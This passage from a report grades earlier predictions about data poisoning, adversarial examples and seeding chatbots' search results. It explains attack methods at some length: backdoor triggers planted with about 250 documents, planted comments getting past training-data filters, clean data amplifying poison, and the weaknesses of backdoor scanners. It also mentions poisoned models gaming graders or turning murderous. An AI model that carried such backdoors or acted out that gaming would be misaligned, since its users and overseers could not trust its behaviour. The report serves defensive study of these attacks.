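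A later case on a virus-sharing platform looks more like deliberate pollution of data. According to a 2020 case record in PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had used a program to produce many mutant versions of a single file and uploaded them within a short time. Some of the mutants would not run, but scanners still assigned them to the ransomware family. McAfee spotted the pattern partly because all the samples had the same compile time, the moment someone turned the code into a program. Nobody has identified the uploader or shown that the uploads made any scanner worse.

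#### Tay

Microsoft's Tay is probably the most famous case of poisoning, but the label only partly fits. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced the trolling to a thread on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that began at 11 a.m. on March 23, 2016. The users seemed to be trying things more or less at random, with no inside knowledge of how Tay worked. But Tay had a function that made it repeat whatever a user told it to. An article archived in the AI Incident Database describes the trolls' use of this function as coordinated, after a 4chan post linked to Tay's account and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages.

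A press report from that week, also in the AI Incident Database, found that many of the nastiest of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, though not all, were copies that users had requested. Repeating a sentence on command involves no learning, so where Tay was only doing that, the flaw was an ordinary software feature that Microsoft could have removed before launch. The blog accordingly treats the affair as a failure of software testing. But Tay also used its conversations as training data, which is why PromptRiskDB classes the case as poisoning, as do Biggio and Roli. Repetition and learning probably both contributed to Tay's behaviour, and it is hard to say how much came from each.

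The harm was public abuse and embarrassment for Microsoft. BBC's *Tay* quotes the company's apology, which blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". In a statement quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, Microsoft said it had built in a lot of filtering and tested Tay under a variety of conditions. It finally stopped the abuse by switching Tay off, less than 16 hours after launch.

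#### Reviews and recommendations

App store ratings are also training data of a sort, since the stores use them to decide what to show. In 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star reviews for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's stores to drag down its ranking. Bursztein called it one of the most egregious attempts of that year, but did not say how far the app fell. He also found a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. He advised that complaints and ratings should never trigger a penalty by themselves, and that companies should first check that they are authentic and then weigh them against other evidence.

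Well-documented cases of poisoned recommendation systems are hard to find. One of boyd's examples in 2017 was weev, a well-known troll who used Twitter's advertising tools to show white supremacist material to people interested in social justice. He exploited the advertising system but did not corrupt anything it had learned.

### Altered road signs

In the talk, boyd used altered stop signs to explain how people inject content into a system, but the signs were adversarial examples. The US standards institute's official classification of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists evasion, the attack that uses adversarial examples, separately from data poisoning.

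In the notation of Biggio and Roli, the attacker here leaves w as it is. Given an input x, such as a photograph of a stop sign, the attacker looks for an altered version x′ that makes

(score of the strongest wrong category) − (score of the right category)

as large as possible, while the distance between x and x′ stays below a set limit. Once the result is above zero, the classifier gets the sign wrong. This takes no retraining, so it is much easier to compute than poisoning. Careful checks on the training data wouldn't prevent it either.

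A different experiment from 2017 would have suited boyd's argument better. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, whose result Biggio and Roli reproduce, trained a network on pictures of stop signs that had a small mark on them and were labelled "speed limit". The network then classified stop signs with the mark as speed limit signs. Tampering with training data in this way is called poisoning, and the mark is the trigger of a backdoor.

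Brundage and colleagues concluded from altered stop signs that self-driving cars would give attackers an opportunity to cause crashes. If many vehicles ran identical software, the same input could also make them all fail at once.

Most of the experiments behind this worry tested classifiers that researchers had built themselves. Many also changed the pixels of a digital image, whereas an attack on a real sign has to work against a moving camera, from many distances and in changing light. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) was the first large-scale test of physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some published attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that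 commercial systems commonly store the signs they have detected and their locations. An attacker trying to hide a stop sign would therefore presumably have to fool the camera for the whole approach, because one correct detection might be enough for the system to store the sign.

As of December 2026, there is no well-known malicious attack of this kind on a public road, though one might be mistaken for an ordinary fault in the car. Few people would bother, because somebody who wants to cause a crash at a junction can remove the stop sign, which also affects human drivers.

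Spammers have a much better reason to fool classifiers, and were doing it long before 2017. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers misspelled suspicious words, added innocent ones, and in 2005 began putting their text inside images to get past filters that read only text. Bursztein mentions underground services that tested a malicious file against every antivirus program before the customer used it.

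### The grades

In a September 2017 talk, boyd said that successful data-injection attacks were still mostly confined to research. That was a fair description, though the VirusTotal uploads of 2012 are the main exception and Tay is a partial one. boyd also implied that the attempts would continue and the attackers would improve. The first of the four attempts on Gmail came about two months after the talk, and someone flooded a virus-sharing platform in 2020. But nobody has shown that attempts like these corrupted a working filter the way Nelson and colleagues corrupted SpamBayes. The grade for systems that sort and filter is therefore "attempted without the predicted effect", though, as with other hidden attacks, it is less certain than most.

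Brundage and colleagues expected attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems to become more typical, because those weaknesses remained unsolved and AI would soon be in many more places. They were right on both points, but attackers also compare each method with the alternatives, as the road signs show. The warning cannot be scored, because "more typical" is a claim about the share of all attacks. Nobody measured that share in 2018, when spammers had already been evading filters for more than a decade, or in February 2023, when the five-year limit ran out.

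The report also gave two more specific warnings. The first was that attackers could secretly use data poisoning to damage consumer AI models or plant backdoors in them. The grade for this is "attempted without the predicted effect", which is slightly generous because the closest real case within the five years is the 2020 flood of ransomware samples, and its purpose is unknown. The second was that attackers would crash self-driving cars with adversarial examples, and its grade is "has not happened".

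## Planting text in the training data of language models

The 2017 warning from boyd about Reddit and Twitter data applies most directly to systems that learn from text. According to boyd, engineers could not keep hostile posts out by excluding certain forums, dropping categories of tweets or screening for offensive words. The 2018 warning from Brundage and colleagues about backdoors in consumer models also applies to these systems.

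Both warnings came before ChatGPT, and training datasets have grown since then. Companies now train language models on a large part of the public web, so anyone who can post a comment might add a little to the training data.

### How a language model picks up a backdoor

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens a little more likely. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

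Suppose an attacker publishes several hundred pages in which a rare phrase always comes just before a claim that a certain bank is insolvent. Each time the phrase appears in pretraining, the model becomes more likely to follow it with the claim. Hardly any other page contains the phrase, so little in the rest of the data counteracts this effect. Most users never type the phrase, and neither do the company's testers, so the model seems normal.

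Researchers had been hiding behaviours in simpler systems for years. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel was the first to hide one in a neural network, in 2013, so Brundage and colleagues were extrapolating from laboratory work. The trigger doesn't have to be a single phrase. Researchers have since split triggers into pieces scattered through a conversation, and in one case fine-tuning the model set off the hidden behaviour.

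Outside a laboratory, the attacker's page first has to reach the training data. A crawler, a program that copies web pages, must collect it. Other software extracts the main text, discards pages that are in the wrong language, repetitive or badly written, and removes duplicates. Even if the page changes the model, fine-tuning may undo the change. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, so it is hard to say how likely an attack is to succeed from start to finish.

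### 250 documents

Until recently, researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would be much harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents as the training data grows, at least for simple backdoors. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The rest, which had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got half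 or twice that amount. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

The researchers made each poisoned document by taking up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text and adding a trigger phrase, followed by several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output, which is roughly how unpredictable each token is. A rise of 50 indicated clear degradation. The rise was more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

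The difference between the old assumption and the result grows with model size. The table uses the researchers' average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed at 0.1 percent | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 250 |
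| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 250 |

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

A fixed number of poisoned examples may be enough because larger models also learn more from each example. That seems to make up for the extra clean text, which would rarely contain the trigger anyway. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned an open model from Meta to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

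If this holds for bigger models, poisoning gets easier as they grow, because the attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to put them. But making a model produce gibberish is a rather undemanding test. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and Fortune (2025) reported their view that this backdoor was unlikely to pose a significant risk in the most advanced models. Anthropic said in its account of the study that it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules than to make it produce gibberish.

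Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. An attacker's main problem was probably always getting poisoned text into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. Anthropic pointed out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single poisoned page could simply make the page longer.

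### Getting past the filters

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already shown that an attacker could plant text by buying expired web addresses that public data sets still listed, or by editing Wikipedia shortly before someone copied it. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in one modern training collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a much larger opportunity for attack, the comment sections of ordinary websites.

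They called their method HalfLife. It estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in training data by multiplying the chances of getting through each step:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first figure they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training sets, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. They then replaced the real comments in their copies of the pages with short planted questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average. The extraction software kept 71.9 percent of these. Finally, they ran the pages through the filters that the makers of an open language model had published, and 5.5 percent passed. Removing duplicates made no further difference. So

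0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent of all pages. This is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share.

At that rate an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training data, and most attempts would fail because the page had no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 comments, which is not many for an automated program.

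That estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The figure of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, far longer than a 37-word comment. Graf and colleagues simulated the planting instead of posting on live websites, many of which might block automated comments, and tested only one set of filters. Some developers now use AI to rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The 250-document experiment used a gibberish attack, the kind that rewriting removes most easily.

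Graf and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When the comments made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, the largest model preferred the attacker's company 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the preference fell to 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for the clean model. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. A full-sized commercial model might therefore keep almost none of it.

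Backdoors with a trigger may last longer than general preferences, such as one for Citroën. Earlier researchers found that gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. According to Microsoft, several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor planted in an Anthropic experiment. One likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning examples don't contain the trigger, so they never correct the response to it. A preference for Citroën, however, can come up in any conversation about cars. None of these experiments followed a planted page from a public website to a finished commercial chatbot.

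### Why cleaning may not be enough

The filters in the HalfLife study screen for poor writing, not malice. A company could in principle add filters for suspicious content, but two recent experiments suggest that boyd was right to doubt that this would be enough.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a small language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that contained nothing but numbers, so a person reading the data would have found no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

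Adding clean data thus made the poison stronger. The researchers' explanation can be written as a simple sum. Let the tendency to answer in German be a × (the prompt asks for a list of numbers) + b × (the prompt mentions Michael), where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. In the poisoned data both are always true, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit equally well, and training tends to put the weight on a. The model then answers a request for a short story in English, even if the request mentions Michael. The clean lists contain the number task without Michael and without the German influence, so they force a towards 0. To fit the poisoned lists, b then has to be close to 1, and the name alone is enough to make the model answer in German.

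Neither longer training on the poisoned lists alone nor the extra clean data alone produced the effect. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, led to German answers at most 4 percent of the time. A company that tested a suspicious batch of data in isolation would probably have concluded that it was harmless.

This experiment requires the attacker to use the same base model as the victim, but the effect does not depend on that. Clarke and colleagues also used a list of outdated bird names from an 1838 book, which tends to make models answer in a nineteenth-century style. Adding modern bird names raised the share of old-fashioned answers to Michael from 8.1 to 71.9 percent. In another test, the poisoned data showed an assistant gaming how its work was graded. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent, but only when the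 model was given the instruction that had accompanied the poisoned examples.

Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of that series. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. Because the training data contained no bad examples, a filter that looks for harmful text would find nothing to remove.

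In both cases the researchers fine-tuned a finished model on data they controlled completely. In Clarke's main experiment, poisoned lists were almost 5 percent of the data, a far larger share than an outsider could expect to plant in pretraining data. The results therefore apply most directly to companies that buy or download data for fine-tuning. But they also show that checking each document for bad content cannot catch every attack, and boyd made a similar point about Reddit and Twitter.

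### What people have tried

Visual artists were among the first outsiders to poison AI training data in large numbers. They use software such as Nightshade, from the University of Chicago, to make barely visible changes to their pictures before posting them online. An image generator trained on these pictures learns wrong associations, such as between the word "dog" and pictures of cats. The artists mostly want to discourage companies from copying their work without permission. It is unclear whether they have damaged any commercial image generator.

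In January 2026 opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain, a similar project aimed at language models. Its organisers ask website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to a supply of faulty code. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, wrote that the project's members reportedly work for major American AI companies. It was unclear how many websites would take part and whether the companies could filter the code out. Faulty code is hard to filter out because it looks much like the ordinary code people post online, which also contains mistakes.

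The same month, someone created r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd news for AI systems to pick up. One headline claimed that US regulators had reclassified vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the forum had about 45,000 subscribers by the summer. Its best-known success came in June 2026, when the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary stated that Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies.

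Some press coverage treated this as data poisoning. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), for example, reported that DuckDuckGo's language model had absorbed the claim. But according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a news site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The system almost certainly retrieved those pages when someone asked the question. The false article gave June 7 as the date of Trump's death, and the database dates the incident to June 25, which would have left less than three weeks to collect the text, train a model on it and release it. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" its software, and it corrected the answer.

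The forum got a false story into an AI product, but no one has shown that any language model learned anything false from it during training. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the forum was clearly satire. A system that collects text automatically may not recognise satire, but a company can easily exclude r/poisonai, a single forum whose name makes its purpose obvious. Text from people who hide their purpose is harder to exclude. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported, for instance, that companies selling peptides have spammed a Reddit forum on biohacking to influence ChatGPT and Google's AI answers.

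#### Malicious files

Attackers have also planted harmful files on the websites where developers share models, and people often discuss these attacks together with data poisoning. Microsoft explains the difference. A shared model consists of its parameters and the code that runs them. Malware in these files runs as soon as somebody loads the model, and malware scanners can often find it. A poisoned model's files contain no malware. Its hidden behaviour is in the parameters, learned from the training data, so scanners will not notice it.

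Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* calls the threat "no longer theoretical" and cites as an example malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top trending repository on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The malware was a serious attack on the people who downloaded the files, but it is not evidence that anyone had poisoned a model's training data.

#### No confirmed backdoor

As of December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case in which outsiders hid a backdoor in a widely used language model through its training data. The closest candidate is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose safeguards reportedly switched off when a user typed the name of a particular X account. The security company Lakera thought the likely cause was the many jailbreak prompts (messages written to get around a model's rules) that people had posted on X. That explanation is unconfirmed,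 and even if it is right, the people who posted the prompts were probably trying to get around existing models rather than poison a future one.

### Are the attacks rare, or has nobody noticed them?

Successful attacks are probably rare. The attacker can't be sure that a page will get into the training data, may wait months for the next model, and has no easy way to test pages against the company's actual filters. Planting a page for a chatbot to find when it searches the web is a faster way to get it to repeat a false story, as the rabies story showed. Anthropic also argues that defenders have some advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the company can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

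However, a well-made backdoor would be very hard to find. Microsoft built a scanner that looks for several signs of one. For example, backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the poisoned data, and a partial version of the trigger often activates the backdoor. The scanner did well on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the researchers had planted the backdoors in those models themselves. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on models that companies keep private.

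A related experiment suggests that the search could be harder still. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, then had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt to see whether it would reveal the trigger. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. Microsoft's scanner prompts the model in a more specific way, so this experiment tested the idea behind the scanner, not the full tool. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and a company checking its own model would not.

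The lack of cases is more reassuring if investigators were likely to find one. Suppose somebody initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an outsider has planted a backdoor in some popular model. If investigators had a 90 percent chance of finding such a backdoor, their failure to find one should lower the estimate to about 9 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, the estimate should fall to about 47 percent.

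An attack meant to spread a false claim or make a model generally worse succeeds only if it affects many users. Users complain, so the lack of confirmed cases is fairly strong evidence that such attacks are rare or have failed. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how many models contain a backdoor that only its maker knows how to activate. Vectra AI found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any survey or analyst report it checked. The practical obstacles to planting such backdoors still make it more likely that there are few or none, but the lack of discoveries adds little support for that conclusion.

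### The grades

People started writing text for AI companies to train on, as boyd predicted, and they did it on Reddit. The clearest attempts on language models date from 2026, and nobody has shown that any of them changed what a model learned, so the prediction's grade is "attempted without the predicted effect". The related warning, that cleaning the data would not stop such people, cannot be scored because the companies do not publish what their filters catch, though laboratory results support it.

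Brundage and colleagues warned that attackers would secretly damage or backdoor consumer models. This report has already graded that warning "attempted without the predicted effect" because of the files that somebody uploaded to a virus-sharing platform in 2020, and nothing that has happened with language models justifies a higher grade. Poison Fountain is an attempt to damage language models, but its organisers announced it publicly, almost three years after the February 2023 deadline, and it has no proven result. The grade for hidden backdoors in language models is "has not happened", though such an attack could have gone unnoticed.

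## Feeding false material to chatbots that search the web

The rabies story about Donald Trump almost certainly reached DuckDuckGo's AI summary through live search, and the most popular chatbots now also search the web while they answer. A page published in the morning can therefore shape an answer the same day.

### How retrieval works

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. The language model turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a list of pages, each with a snippet of about 25 words. The chatbot's software takes the snippets, or longer extracts if it can open the pages, then ranks and cuts them to fit the limit on how much text the model can receive. It gives the model the remaining text with the original question. The model then writes an answer, usually with links to some of the pages.

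Fetching pages while answering a question is called retrieval. It does not change the model's parameters, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to retrain the model. The effect is also less permanent than that of poisoning the training data, because it ends when the page drops out of the search results.

In February 2026 a journalist tested the hot-dog question. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes the journalist's account. The journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page for a personal website that ranked the journalist first, citing a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not. Sometimes the chatbots added that the page might be a joke. Despite the title of Schneier's post, a day is far too short for the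 page to have entered the training data, so the chatbots must have fetched it.

It probably helped that nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so the search engines had nothing better to offer.

### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, had already named this weakness a "data void", meaning a search term with few or no good results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. The first page of results was mostly material that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone could fairly easily have got a new page onto that first page by including the town's name and doing a little work to help it rank. People looked at the second page of results for fewer than 3 percent of Bing queries.

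Some voids last for years. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and that the first site he found belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens. Hardly anyone outside white supremacist circles made websites using that phrase. Other voids open for a few hours when news breaks. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people on Twitter and Reddit tried to link the town and the gunman to the left-wing Antifa movement while searches turned up almost nothing else. Within hours they had influenced the first page of search results, and Newsweek had put the rumour in a headline.

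Golebiewski and boyd did not think removing bad pages would work, because new ones would take their place. They thought somebody had to fill the gaps with good material.

Neither this paper nor the 2017 talk mentions a system that searches the web and then writes its own answer. In the talk, boyd treated the gaming of search engines as a familiar problem and the corruption of training data as a separate one that was about to arrive. Retrieval combines the two. An attacker manipulates search results, as Dan Savage's readers did with results for Rick Santorum's name, and an AI system restates them in its own words.

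The idea of the data void applies to chatbots with only small changes. In 2018 a person had to type the rare phrase, so manipulators planted such phrases on talk radio or in Wikipedia to get people to search for them. A chatbot writes its own queries and may search for a phrase the user has never heard of. The user gets a finished answer instead of a page of links, and so has less reason to notice that a source looks odd.

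### Who is seeding, and how we know

Seeding means publishing material online so that chatbots will learn it or cite it. A chatbot's false answer doesn't prove that anyone seeded the claim. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that chatbots also pick up stories that propagandists spread widely for human readers, such as those of the Russian operation Storm-1516.

The clearest evidence of intent is in contracts paid for by the Israeli government. *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article that draws on The Guardian's reporting, describes the work of Clock Tower X, the company of Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. The company built ten websites with material about Israel. Its tasks under the contract include making sites and content that can influence how OpenAI's GPT words its answers.

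The other project was the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looked like an American think tank. It published 124 reports, more than 560,000 words, in nine days. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* (2026), 73 of them appeared within two days. Nearly every title was a question of the kind people type into a chatbot. The reports had no named authors, and journalists found no sign that the institute existed as a separate legal entity. US registration documents connect the project to an advertising firm, Piro, which worked for Israel's state advertising agency through a subcontract and had orders worth about $1 million. After the press noticed, the site acknowledged the connection but said that the sponsor did not choose topics or approve conclusions. The reports cite the World Bank and UN bodies, and much of the deception seems to have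 been about who was behind the reports.

The Russian case is much larger, but the evidence of what its organisers want is weaker. The Pravda ("truth") network copies articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers onto its own sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian and named after parts of Ukraine. Viginum, the French government's disinformation watchdog, exposed the network in February 2024, and CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* connects it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

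Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, wrote in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the Pravda network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day. They wrote that it aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. They cited John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow and who told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was around in Moscow, but he is not known to run the network. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had also concluded a month before NewsGuard that the network seemed to be meant for chatbots. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has published a document about Pravda comparable to Clock Tower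 X's contract.

The European Union has since sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, but the network was still publishing dozens of articles about Ukraine in a single day when the Atlantic Council's research lab wrote *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

Companies also seed material, as the peptide sellers did on Reddit. Reports in April 2026 described a covert trade in China in manipulating AI models' answers. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an entry in an incident database, blames this trade for misleading recommendations, disrupted markets and threats to political security. But the entry's summary is AI-generated, names no company or model, and groups false data with backdoors. The entry is decent evidence that people sell such services, but we can learn little from it about how well they work.

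### How often the material reaches an answer

The best-known figure comes from the March 2025 audit by NewsGuard, which tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim, which produced 450 responses. According to ITC.ua (2025), a Ukrainian technology site, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55 percent of cases, debunked it in 48.22 percent and gave no answer in 18.22 percent.

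Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues repeated part of the test on April 22, 2025 and got a very different result. Their study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They tested four chatbots with 13 prompts sent from Manchester and Bern, and ran each combination four times.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
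| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in 3 ways | 13 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 151 (34 percent) | 21 (5 percent) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12 percent) | 34 (8 percent) |

The figure of 56 links comes from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. The two tests roughly agree on links but disagree on how often the chatbots went along with what the network published. Several differences in method help explain the disagreement.

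A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated somebody who wanted help spreading a falsehood. Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that these prompts were more likely to produce false information, although the neutral and leading questions produced some as well. If a chatbot writes a false article because a user asked for one, its safeguards have failed, but this is not necessarily a success for the Pravda network.

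The results also depend on which claims are tested. Alyukov and colleagues used five prompts from NewsGuard, five of their own about obscure details that only Pravda had covered, and three about widely debunked claims. They collected 32 responses to each prompt. NewsGuard's prompts led to 14 Pravda links in 160 responses (9 percent), the obscure ones to 20 in 160 (12.5 percent), and the widely debunked claims to none in 96.

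Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as repeating a claim only if it confirmed the claim. They accused NewsGuard of also counting answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation, and complained that it had not published its full prompts or coding rules. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunking, so it is hard to say how many answers this affects.

Finally, the average depends heavily on which chatbots are in the sample. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Almost all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot, which must have linked to the network in roughly three of every ten answers. The 8 percent average is therefore rather misleading, because one of the four chatbots had a serious problem with linking to Pravda and the others had almost none. Most of the links came with some caution, but among the answers that linked to Pravda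 without using it to support a claim, about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

For ordinary questions, the lower figure is probably the better guide, but even that is too high, because both groups started from claims they knew the network had published, and most people never ask about those.

The chatbots may also have improved. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that they failed on Pravda claims 24 percent of the time in May. That figure includes cases in which the chatbot gave no answer, while the 33 percent figure for March does not. Counted the same way, the March figure was 52 percent, so the failure rate fell by more than half, if the two sets of claims were equally hard.

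#### Manipulation or a gap in the data?

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the Pravda links reflected data voids, not manipulation. They reasoned that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, the links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but they appeared only for questions on which reputable sources offered little information.

This is good evidence that false articles have not changed what the models learned in training. It is much weaker evidence against seeding for retrieval, because a seeded page would be expected to surface in the same pattern. Such a page has little chance of surfacing on a major story covered by the BBC and Reuters, but a good chance on a subject that nobody else has covered. The data void explains why a chatbot found the page, but not why somebody put it there.

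Alyukov and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They argued that Pravda translates everything it can find, whether or not Western media have covered it, whereas a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. But a network that publishes almost 10,000 articles a day will fill some voids by chance, even if it doesn't target them.

Other tests found that a question's subject and wording make a large difference. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, studied chatbots' use of Russian state media for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. According to The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, the chatbots cited Russian sources in 28.5 percent of answers about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, but in at most 10 percent of those about war crimes or refugees. ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often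 for manipulatively slanted questions as for neutral ones.

In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported on a test of five models in three languages. All five favourably cited R-FBI, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, and 16.6 percent of the responses could have served as propaganda. This is a looser standard than NewsGuard's or Alyukov's, so the percentages are not comparable, but the result shows that the problem persisted after the 2025 models.

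In June and August 2026, staff at Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, asked chatbots directly for material from RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets that the EU has blocked. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied, while Gemini and the French chatbot Vibe gave in after repeated requests. These requests don't show seeding, because the users asked for the outlets by name. But Meta's chatbot refused, which shows that a company can block known outlets if it wants to. Blocking works less well against copies. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted.

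### Planted comments

A propagandist who comments on a popular Reddit thread does not have to get a new website into the search results, because the thread is already there. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), at Cornell Tech, studied this risk for deep-research agents, which are chatbots that split a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. Their paper, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, reports that these agents are vulnerable, even though so many searches might be expected to dilute any single bad source.

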